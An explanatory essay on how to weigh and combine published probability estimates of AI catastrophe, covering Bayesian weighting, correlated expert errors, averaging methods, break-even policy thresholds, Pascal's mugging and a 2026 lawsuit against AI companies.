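Suppose a reader gives AI a 1% chance of killing all humans by 2036, then hears that Hubinger gives it 10%. (Hubinger said "above 10%", but an exact number makes the arithmetic easier.) A reader who ignores Hubinger stays at 1%, and one who trusts him completely moves to 10%. How far anyone else moves depends on how reliable they think Hubinger's judgement is compared with their own.

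### A formula for the weight

People tend to misjudge small probabilities by a multiple, so it helps to work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). On this scale, confusing 0.1% with 1% is about as large an error as confusing 0.01% with 0.1%. The reader's 1% becomes −4.60 and Hubinger's 10% becomes −2.20.

Let *x* be the right answer in log-odds, meaning the credence that a perfect reasoner would reach from all the evidence now available. A reported estimate *y* is then

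*y* = *x* + *b* + *e*

Here *b* is bias, the amount by which this kind of source is too high or too low on average, and *e* is noise, which averages zero and has a variance of σ². The reader also has a prior, the view they held before hearing the report, with a variance of τ². A large τ² means the reader isn't very sure of that view.

If the noise and the prior both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule weights each by the inverse of its variance. The report's share of the total weight is (1/σ²) ÷ (1/τ² + 1/σ²), which simplifies to

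*w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The reader subtracts any known bias from the report, then moves a fraction *w* of the way towards it. If Hubinger has no known bias, the results are these:

| Weight on Hubinger's 10% | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% |
| 0.75 | 5.8% |

Halfway from 1% to 10% is 3.2% instead of 5.5% because moving from 1% to 3.2% multiplies the odds by 3.3, and so does moving from 3.2% to 10%.

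Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommended this kind of weighting to donors in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Some donors were multiplying rough guesses to estimate how much good a charity did per dollar, then treating the answer as decisive. Karnofsky thought this was a mistake even if the guesses were as likely to be too low as too high. Similarly, most people would rather eat at a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars than at one with three reviews averaging five. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the mathematics of the weighting.

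The formula fits p(doom) imperfectly because it treats a report as a raw measurement, one that doesn't yet reflect background knowledge. If a faulty thermometer shows 45°C in January, whoever reads it has to allow for January being cold. Hubinger, however, already knows that most technologies haven't killed everyone, and has presumably allowed for it. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* says that when a measurement already includes such knowledge, the best guess is the measurement itself. A reader who lowers Hubinger's 10% because most technologies are safe may therefore be counting the same fact twice.

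The reader should still discount the 10% for mistakes Hubinger may have made, including mistakes in adjusting it. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that a less well-supported estimate deserves less weight even after someone has tried to adjust it for its weak support.

### Choosing the variances

A weather forecaster's past errors show how large σ² is. No one has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes, so readers have to judge σ² for themselves, and a weight based on that judgement, such as 0.25, is also untested. Cooke's calibration questions can measure an expert's errors on related subjects, but someone still has to judge how much larger the errors are on AI catastrophe.

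The strength of the prior is a judgement too. GiveWell gives the example of BeerAdvocate, a beer-ranking site that starts each beer with the equivalent of ten average reviews. Ten real five-star reviews therefore move a beer's score only halfway from the site's average of 3.66 to 5. Karnofsky saw no formal justification for choosing ten instead of one or a hundred, and he recalled that the rankings had changed dramatically when the site weakened its prior.

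The disagreement between experts gives some idea of σ². The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament ran from 0.25% to 12%, a distance of 4.0 in log-odds. If the estimates follow a bell curve on that scale, their variance is about 9. If the experts had the same evidence, all of that variance is error, and any mistake they all made adds more.

A reader with a τ² of 1 is about two-thirds sure that the right odds are within a factor of 2.7 of their own. If σ² is 9, this reader should give one expert's estimate a weight of 0.1, so an estimate of 10% would move them from 1% to only 1.3%. But few readers have good reason to be that sure. If a reader's 1% is the same sort of guesswork as the experts' estimates, τ² should also be about 9, and the weight rises to 0.5.

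This is a problem for the most dismissive view of the estimates. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal concludes that they are too uncertain to be informative. If so, the reader's own estimate is probably uninformative too, unless they have a better source for it. The formula justifies ignoring other people's guesses only if the reader's own view is much better supported than a guess.

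### A hundred experts who make the same mistake

If *n* experts each have error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the error in their average has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). Adding experts brings this variance closer to σ²ρ, but never below it. The table shows the weight that a reader with τ² = 1 should give to the experts' average when σ² = 4.

| Number of experts | Weight if errors are independent | Weight if errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
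|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.33 |

A hundred experts with correlated errors deserve about as much weight as two with independent errors. If the hundred experts' average estimate is 10%, a reader who started at 1% should move to 2.2%. If their errors were independent, the reader should move to 9.2%.

Experts can make the same errors because they have read the same work, had the same training or been influenced by the wording of a survey question. As titotal points out, a community can settle on an estimate of 5% because one prominent thinker guessed it first.

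So finding people who formed their views differently matters more than finding more people. In the example, adding another hundred experts of the same kind would raise the weight from 0.331 to 0.332, while adding one expert whose errors are independent of the others' would raise the combined weight on all the reports to 0.43.

### When the reasoning behind an estimate may be wrong

The weighting formula treats error as a matter of degree, but sometimes an argument is simply unsound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the probability of catastrophe *if the argument for it is sound*. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

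P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

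The same thing happens with low estimates of AI risk. Suppose someone's reasoning puts the risk at 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that the reasoning is flawed, in which case the risk would be 5%. The overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. The table applies the same 10% chance of a flaw and 5% risk if flawed to other estimates.

| Estimate if the reasoning is sound | Estimate allowing for a flaw |
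|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.50% |
| 0.1% | 0.59% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 90.5% |

Distrusting an estimate therefore moves it towards the fallback, not towards zero. This lowers Yampolskiy's 99.99% but raises a sceptic's 0.1%. Very low estimates, such as 0.001% and 0.1%, end up almost the same.

Assuming a 10% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. If each has a 96.5% chance of being good enough, the whole argument has only about a 90% chance of being sound. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many other papers have flaws that don't require retraction. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of the drug charts researchers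 have checked. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no established theory behind them, so they presumably have a much higher chance of a serious flaw.

Physics provides an extreme case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Nobody can be that sure an argument is sound. If the argument had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant only a one in a billion chance of disaster, the probability of disaster would be about 10⁻¹². That is still tiny, but it is more than 10²⁸ times the calculated figure.

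The fallback has a large effect on the answer, and people can choose it badly. titotal describes a man called Ed who knows little about supervolcanoes. Ed thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a huge eruption in the next 50 years, so he says 5%. He has treated ignorance as evidence of danger, and his figure is roughly 700 times the best scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000. A sceptic could likewise reject the 5% fallback in the table, and with a fallback of 0.1% the total would stay at 0.1%. Anyone who uses the formula has to ask what they would believe about AI if they had never seen this argument, and why.

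A second argument for the same conclusion helps a lot if its flaws are independent of the first one's. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%, which would lower the 0.59% to 0.15%. Two arguments that both assume companies will recall dangerous AI systems in time would help much less, because both could fail if that assumption is wrong.

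### Averaging people who disagree

Suppose three people give estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 30%. Their arithmetic mean is 10.4%. Another method is to convert each estimate to odds, multiply the three odds together, take the cube root and convert the result back to a probability. This method, the geometric mean of odds, is equivalent to averaging log-odds and gives 1.6%.

The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to the highest estimate, and the geometric mean to the lowest. If the most sceptical person drops from 0.1% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls to 0.16%. If that person says zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others estimate. If the most worried person instead goes from 30% to 60%, the arithmetic mean almost doubles to 20.4%, while the geometric mean rises only to 2.4%.

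The arithmetic mean is right if one of the three has the correct model of the world and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is 5.5%, by the same rule that Ord and colleagues use for flawed arguments. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are reading the same evidence with some error, and the errors are about equally likely to multiply or divide the odds. For 10% and 1%, it gives 3.2%, the same as a weight of 0.5 in the weighting formula.

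Neither average works when people have different evidence. Suppose two investigators both start at 1%, and each finds a separate clue that multiplies the odds by 11, so both report 10%. Someone who knows both clues should multiply the odds by 121 and reach 55%, far above either report. Most people who publish a p(doom) have read many of the same arguments, so combining their estimates this way would count those arguments repeatedly.

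The choice of average is central to a dispute over Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest about AI forecasts. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely they thought each of six steps to catastrophe was, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. Bates adapted the steps from Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying the group's average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

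Bates then created 5,000 artificial forecasts, taking the answer to each step from a randomly chosen respondent. Their geometric mean of odds was only 1.6%, and more than half were below 3%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people had missed this because they reason badly about chains of uncertain steps. Because the probabilities are multiplied, one low answer can greatly reduce the total, and a high answer to another step can't make up for it. Changing a step from 90% to 9% divides the total by ten, but changing it from 90% to 100% raises the total by only a ninth.

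The reasoning about chains is sound, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right credence. If the artificial forecasts represent worlds we might live in, the chance of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean, about 9.7%. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 35% should say 18%, even though the geometric mean of the odds gives 7%. Similarly, the weighting formula gives the middle of the reader's range, not the average probability. With τ² and σ² both equal to 1, Hubinger's report moves the middle from 1% to 3.2% and the average from about 1.6% to 4.0%.

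Drawing each step from a different person can also lower the group's average estimate. If half of a group gives 10% to each of six steps and the other half gives 95%, the sceptics' answers multiply to one in a million and the worriers' to 74%, for an average of 37%. Shuffling the answers creates forecasts that are high on some steps and low on others, which nobody in the group believes, and the average falls to 2.1%. In Bates's data, multiplying each person's own six answers gives an arithmetic mean of about 17%, so shuffling removed almost half of the estimated risk.

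Bates acknowledges that the method is fragile if answers to different steps are correlated. A few very low answers also pull down the 1.6% estimate, which rises to about 7% if the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question are left out. The advice to look at the whole spread of estimates still holds. A single average doesn't show whether the risk could easily be either very low or very high, and if it could, it is worth paying for research to find out which.

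### Extreme estimates

With a fixed σ², the weighting formula gives strange results for extreme reports. A reader at 1% who gives Yampolskiy's 99.99% a weight of 0.2 would move to 14%, much further than if they gave Hubinger's 10% the same weight. Yet many readers would see such confidence as a sign of poor judgement.

In a warning to donors, Karnofsky considers someone who claims that an action has an enormous value *X*, when the error in the claim could easily be as large as *X*. If most actions have a value near zero, with a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). A claim of 2 is adjusted to 0.4 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so beyond a certain point, bigger claims deserve less attention.

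Applied to log-odds with a τ² of 1, this rule would move a reader from 1% to about 1.4% on hearing Hubinger's 10%, and to less than 1.1% on hearing Yampolskiy's 99.99%. The rule is reasonable for claims with little support, but it is easy to abuse because it lets anyone treat disagreement as proof that the other person is unreliable. Before using it, a reader should look for some other sign of unreliability, such as an argument whose steps all have to be nearly certain.

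An estimate can also mislead because someone picked it for being the highest. The option that looks best tends to turn out worse than expected, which is called the optimizer's curse. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased. If several options are equally good and each estimate contains some error, the highest estimate is usually too high.

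The same applies to someone who picks the most alarming of many experts' estimates. Suppose the right probability is 1% and ten experts make independent, unbiased errors with a variance of 4 in log-odds. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will have odds about 22 times too high, or a probability of around 18%. The lowest will be around 0.05%. A newspaper might quote the highest and a sceptic the lowest, and both figures may come from honest, careful experts.

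Muehlhauser and Karnofsky both recommend pulling each estimate towards a prior. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) criticises this remedy, which Muehlhauser had called straightforward. For an unprecedented event, choosing the prior can be as hard as the original problem. A simpler precaution against the part of the error that comes from selecting among estimates is to find out how many were available and use all of them.

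### Whose judgement to trust

According to the equal weight view, one position in the philosophical debate about disagreement, someone who disagrees with an equally capable and well-informed person should give both opinions the same weight. If two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get £31 and £34, and each is right about as often as the other, neither has a good reason to prefer their own answer. In the weighting formula, τ² then equals σ² and the weight is 0.5.

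The friends know how often each of them is right, but people who disagree about AI catastrophe don't know this about each other. They also have to decide whose opinions to count. Giving every person an equal say would let the thousands of researchers in the AI Impacts survey outweigh the superforecasters. If each group got an equal say instead, the answer would depend on how someone defined the groups.

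Deferring to experts means setting the weight close to 1, as most of us do when a structural engineer says that a bridge is unsafe. It works when there are recognised experts who mostly agree. On AI catastrophe, the obvious candidates disagree by large factors, and critics doubt that people who build AI are experts on this subject at all. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. (Todd's comparison was kinder, finding that company leaders had been only somewhat too early.)

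Even if Ball is right, insiders' estimates should get some weight, because a reader would learn nothing from them only if they had no connection with the truth. If insiders' odds usually run three times too high, a reader can correct for that by dividing the odds by three, which turns Hubinger's 10% into 3.6%. If insiders are merely erratic, σ² is larger and the reader should move less.

*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) suggests a more selective kind of deference. Marcus dismisses Coxon's warning that humanity might be gone within five years, but defends Coxon against personal attacks and distinguishes what Coxon is in a position to know from what is outside Coxon's expertise. Coxon spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and so can say what many people there think. A reader could treat Carlsmith's premises similarly, giving insiders' views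 a lot of weight on how hard AI systems are to control and much less on whether governments would react in time.

The remaining option is to judge the arguments oneself. The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes trying to do this in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Jacob Tsimerman had just won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. He asked Gowers to advise his new institute, and Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he should be. Gowers had always worried more about climate change, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI.

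Gowers had put off looking into the subject, partly because he feared what he might feel obliged to do if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years. He describes the debate as a series of layers. The first contains the objections that occur to people straight away, the second the standard replies, the third the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025 he had recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Gowers's main argument was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. He now thinks he offered little more than first-layer arguments.

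Gowers took his disagreement with Tsimerman as a sign that his own opinion might be poorly supported, which in the formula means a larger τ². He set about improving that opinion instead of moving halfway towards Tsimerman's. He says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position on the risk. Working to improve one's own opinion is a sensible response for someone with the time and training, and it avoids having to decide which experts to count.

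Reading arguments has its own sources of error. Someone can have a reply to every objection and still be wrong, so the number of layers of reply doesn't show which side is right. Gowers's essay is largely a reaction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A reader who starts from one side's best book will meet the objections that side chose to address. A good writer can also make a weak step sound convincing to someone who doesn't know the field.

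Once someone has read the arguments, the estimates of the people who made them should move that reader's view less. Before Gowers read the book, Yudkowsky's confidence was evidence that there might be strong arguments Gowers hadn't heard. Afterwards Gowers had heard many of them, so moving his view further towards Yudkowsky's because Yudkowsky finds them convincing would partly count them twice. Yudkowsky's confidence can still add information, because it reflects his judgement of how strong the arguments are and anything he knows that isn't in the book.

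## What is at stake in setting the estimates aside or acting on them?

Gowers can take as long as he likes over the arguments, but a government may have to vote on an AI safety bill next month. It can decide without an exact probability, as long as it knows whether the risk is high enough for the bill's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks.

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the policy, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, *r* the share of the risk that the policy would remove and *C* the policy's cost. Without the policy, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss is (1 − *r*)*pL*, plus the cost *C*. The policy is worthwhile if *rpL* is greater than *C*, which happens when *p* is above

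*p*\* = *C*/(*rL*)

This is the break-even probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and three policies would each remove a tenth of the risk.

| Cost of the policy | Break-even probability | Published estimates above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01% | Nearly all |
| 0.1 | 1% | Most AI experts' medians for this century, but not the superforecasters' 0.38% |
| 5 | 50% | A few individuals', such as Yampolskiy's 99.99% |

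The estimates cover different events and dates, so the last column is only a rough guide. Its units can be converted to dollars. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4.4 quadrillion. The three policies would then cost $44 billion, $4.4 trillion and $220 trillion. The middle figure is about a seventh of a year's US output, and the largest is about seven years' output.

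A reader whose own estimate is 0.5% should support the cheapest policy and oppose the most expensive one, however much weight they give to Hubinger's 10%. Only their support for the middle policy depends on that weight. By the log-odds formula, their estimate passes the 1% needed to support it once the weight is above about 0.23. The weight would affect support for the cheapest policy only for a reader who started much lower, such as one at one in a million, who would have to give Hubinger's estimate a weight of about 0.4 before supporting that policy.

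### How much would the policy help?

The share of the risk that a policy removes matters as much as the risk itself. If the most expensive policy removed 90% of the risk instead of 10%, its break-even probability would fall from 50% to 5.6%, and many published estimates would be high enough to justify the policy.

A p(doom) doesn't show how much preventive work reduces the risk. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates this with asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be about zero, but people would still need to deflect them. For asteroids, forecasters can estimate the risk without any human action, then subtract the risk that remains with it to see how much deflection helps. The commenter thinks this is hopeless for AI because companies make their systems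 more controllable as an ordinary part of building a good product, so nobody can say what "no safety work" would look like.

The commenter has found a gap in most published estimates, but forecasters can fill it by giving two probabilities, one with the policy and one without. Noetel's experts did this for dangerous AI capabilities, putting the risk at 21.5% without new safety measures and 12% with them, which implies that the measures would remove about 44% of the risk. The 44% has no more of a track record than the 21.5%, but it is at least an estimate of the policy's effect, which is what a legislature is asking about.

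### What "setting aside" can mean

Some people who set the estimates aside treat the risk as zero, which means that preventing a catastrophe cannot justify the cost of any policy. Few people defend this position openly, but an official can adopt it unintentionally by leaving catastrophe out of a cost-benefit analysis for lack of a reliable number.

Other people ignore published estimates but keep their own, so their decisions depend on what they already believed. An official who puts the probability at 0.5% would support only the cheapest of the three policies, while a colleague who puts it at 3% would support the middle one too, though both could truthfully say they had ignored the published estimates.

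People can also decide on grounds unrelated to the size of the risk. A legislature might refuse to ban open AI models because it thinks people have a right to share software, or require safety tests because it requires them for other powerful products. These reasons don't imply any probability, but the objection that a policy costs too much for such a speculative danger does. Someone who raises it against the middle policy but supports the cheapest is acting as if the risk were between 0.01% and 1%, provided they accept the example's figures for the loss and the share of the risk removed.

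### Who has to prove what?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to put legitimacy before forecasts. Citizens can't opt out of a law, so a policymaker who acts on a forecast has to explain it to them, and can do so only if the forecaster has explained it first. Someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby owes no such explanation, because people can ignore the tip. The explanation matters more when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall much more on some people than on others. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policymakers to ignore surveys that only combine researchers' answers.

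Those who would set the catastrophe estimates aside would still let governments use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. Forecasters can build a track record on those, and a government preparing for job losses doesn't need reasons that satisfy every reasonable person.

This argument is strongest against bans and other coercion. It is much weaker against public funding for safety research, since governments fund plenty of research whose value reasonable people dispute. Under this argument, a government also needs to give reasons more than calibrated numbers. A minister who defended a law by going through Carlsmith's six premises would be explaining it to the public, though not necessarily convincingly.

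Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies against AI catastrophe that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". Better security for hospital computers might qualify, because it would also protect patients from human criminals. If that benefit alone exceeds the cost, the policy is worthwhile even if the probability of AI catastrophe is zero.

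Requiring this of every policy, however, has the same effect as treating the risk as zero. The cheapest policy in the example would fail the requirement if preventing catastrophe were its only benefit, even though it breaks even at 0.01%. Another commenter on the essay accepts the recommendation but asks whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Better hospital security would be worth buying at any level of risk, but it would be far too little for a 10% chance of extinction.

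### The emergency room and the courtroom

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He is responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks today. Price replies that society can deal with both, and that *Nature* didn't have the expertise to dismiss the warnings with anything like the certainty required.

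Price also rejects waiting for better probabilities. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise, contested figures drawn from experts' judgement. When "doing nothing" is one of the options, people who refuse to use those figures are still making a decision.

Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms with criminal courts. Emergency rooms test many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. How sure each should be before acting depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a heart attack is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary test, doctors should test anyone whose risk is above 1%. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting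 a guilty one, a jury should convict only when more than 91% sure.

Price in effect compares AI risk to a medical emergency, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to a court case. Each comparison suits different policies. Testing AI systems for dangerous abilities is like a medical test, since the burden is small compared with the harm it might prevent. A long ban on developing AI is more like a prison sentence, because it places a heavy burden on people who may have been doing nothing dangerous.

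Price's main example is the Challenger launch. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters, had warned of a catastrophe six months before the launch. The evening before it, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but NASA officials objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers.

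Suppose delaying the launch would have cost $1 million and halved the risk of losing the Shuttle and its crew, a loss valued at $2 billion. Delay would then have been worthwhile if the risk of launching on schedule was above 0.1%. NASA should have launched if the managers' usual estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right, and waited if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right. This was a middle case because the break-even point lay between the two estimates, and choosing the wrong one led to seven deaths.

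Price acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Boisjoly's team had designed the part they were worried about, and NASA had a procedure for hearing their objections, however badly it worked. A third difference favours caution about AI, because about eight billion lives are at stake, compared with seven in the launch. But stopping AI development would mean giving up far more than delaying a launch until the weather improves, and Price's slogan leaves out that loss.

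He suggests commercial aviation as a better standard, with its rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper bound on acceptable risk. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times as high. That is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it doesn't determine what to give up to reduce it, because airlines reached their safety record without abandoning flight.

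### Pascal's mugging

If people let large enough stakes make up for any small probability, others can exploit them with wild stories. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks Pascal for his wallet anyway, promising to come back the next day and use magic powers to reward him. Pascal doesn't believe it, so the mugger promises more. If Pascal gives the story a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, a promise of ten quadrillion extra days of happy life is worth ten days on average, which is more than the wallet is worth to him. However small a probability Pascal gives, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make up for it.

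In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is always better than a certain, modest good. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that this view is hard to avoid. Most people would accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for a vastly better prize. Repeating that trade many times leads from a certain good to a minute chance of an enormous one. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to reject one of the trades along the way, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

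Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), rejects fanaticism and would treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. His own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set his at 1 in 10,000, close to the chance that a healthy 56-year-old dies within the day.

Estimates of 1% to 10% are far above both thresholds, and Price dismisses the mugging objection for this reason. At these probabilities, the case for acting also doesn't depend on astronomical stakes. A policy that removes a tenth of a 1% risk saves about eight million lives on average, counting only people alive today. If the risk were one in a billion, the same policy would save less than one life on average, so it would be worth much only to someone who also counted the trillions of people who might live in the future.

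Narayanan and Kapoor compare concern for those future people to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of an eternity in heaven justifies believing in God. The comparison works against someone who would give extinction top priority at any probability above zero. They also object to the argument that a 1% risk to billions of living people would justify drastic policies, but their complaint there is that nobody has shown the 1% to be right. Stating a probability isn't enough, since a mugger could also claim a 10% chance of having magic powers. What matters is the probability readers reach after weighing the evidence, and if that is tiny, the comparison to Pascal's wager applies again.

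The objection can still arise for an individual's contribution. If a donation removes a billionth of a 10% risk, it has a one in ten billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. Buffon would ignore a chance that small, though Monton would not. But if a billion people each declined to donate for that reason, they would forgo donations that together might have removed the entire risk. Discounting small probabilities makes more sense for the danger as a whole than for each person's share in reducing it.

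### The costs of acting

Slowing AI down means waiting longer for whatever good it would do. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. Counting only lives, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is less than a hundredth of a 10% risk but almost three-quarters of a 0.1% risk.

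Restrictions can also concentrate power. If a government allowed only one closely guarded project to build the most capable AI, whoever controlled the project might come to control much else. Suppose the restriction lowered the chance of an AI takeover from 5% to 4% but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 1% to 2.5%. The total chance of an existential catastrophe would rise from 6% to 6.5%.

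A policy might even increase the risk it was meant to reduce, for example if careful companies stopped and reckless ones didn't. Suppose the middle policy has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a tenth. On average it removes only 2% of the risk, so the break-even probability rises from 1% to 5%. If the two chances are equal, the policy has no expected benefit, however high p(doom) is.

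The belief that a pause would make extinction less likely therefore needs its own evidence, just as Narayanan and Kapoor's opposite belief does.

Governments that act on estimates also give people a reason to change them. Campaigners gain by publishing a higher probability of catastrophe if ministers respond to the highest figure in the news, while companies gain by finding someone who will estimate 0.01% if ministers respond to the lowest.

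### What would an ideal planner accept?

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for rapid growth. Without an AI takeover, the economy in the model grows by 1.75% a year. A takeover could raise growth to 30% if the AI's goals match humanity's, but it kills everyone immediately if they don't. The planner, who discounts future wellbeing by 3% a year, must choose between risking a takeover and never building an AI that could take over.

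If *W*₀ is the total value of the slow future and *W*₁ that of the rich one, the gamble is worth (1 − *p*)*W*₁, and the planner should take it only if *p* is below 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁. This threshold depends heavily on θ, defined as in the interest-rate formula. Growth can raise wellbeing without limit if θ is 1 or less, but only up to a ceiling if θ is above 1.

The middle column below contains Growiec and Prettner's results. The last column repeats the calculation with a different starting level of consumption.

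| θ | Highest acceptable risk, as published | Highest acceptable risk, if people start at 50 times the survival minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 (their baseline) | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

The model measures consumption in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive. The published results imply a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. If survival costs $300 a year, everyone in the model already consumes about $14 million a year. People that rich are so close to the ceiling that growth can hardly improve their lives, which is why the baseline planner won't accept even a 0.3% risk to get it. Starting at 50 times the minimum, or $15,000 a year, raises the highest acceptable risk about thirtyfold, so a 5% risk that was unacceptable under the published assumption would become acceptable.

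The discount rate also has odd effects. The baseline planner would accept *certain* extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because discounting at 3% a year leaves everything after that date with 0.28% of the future's total value.

When θ is 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain death because the rich future has infinite value. This is Pascal's mugging, with abundance from AI as the promised reward. An enthusiast who uses the prospect of unlimited abundance to justify a large risk of extinction is open to the same objection as someone who would make any sacrifice to avoid a tiny risk.

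Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay for safety if nobody could stop the AI. With θ at 1, it would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Because the economy would be growing at 30% a year, people who gave up that much would be back at today's standard of living in about seven years. The 87.5% figure also assumes that the payment removes the whole risk. For removing a tenth of it, the same formula gives about 19%.

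Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, citing an estimate of about $50 million in 2020. That conclusion holds up under large changes to the model better than the 0.28% does, since even a hundredth of the 19% would be far more than $50 million. But the model assumes that money can buy safety and estimates only what that safety would be worth. Whether more spending would reduce the risk depends on *r*.

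### Company leaders' warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. The nonprofits accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

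Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own statements against them. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs agree with these warnings, writing that the defendants "are not wrong".

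Even if Amodei's 25% estimate is too badly calibrated for a cost-benefit calculation, it is evidence of what he believed as Anthropic's chief executive while the company kept building AI. Companies can't easily call a danger fanciful when their own leaders have warned about it. Such warnings also partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons that the people under restriction can't reasonably reject, but restrictions would also affect the millions of people who use these products, and they have given no such warnings.

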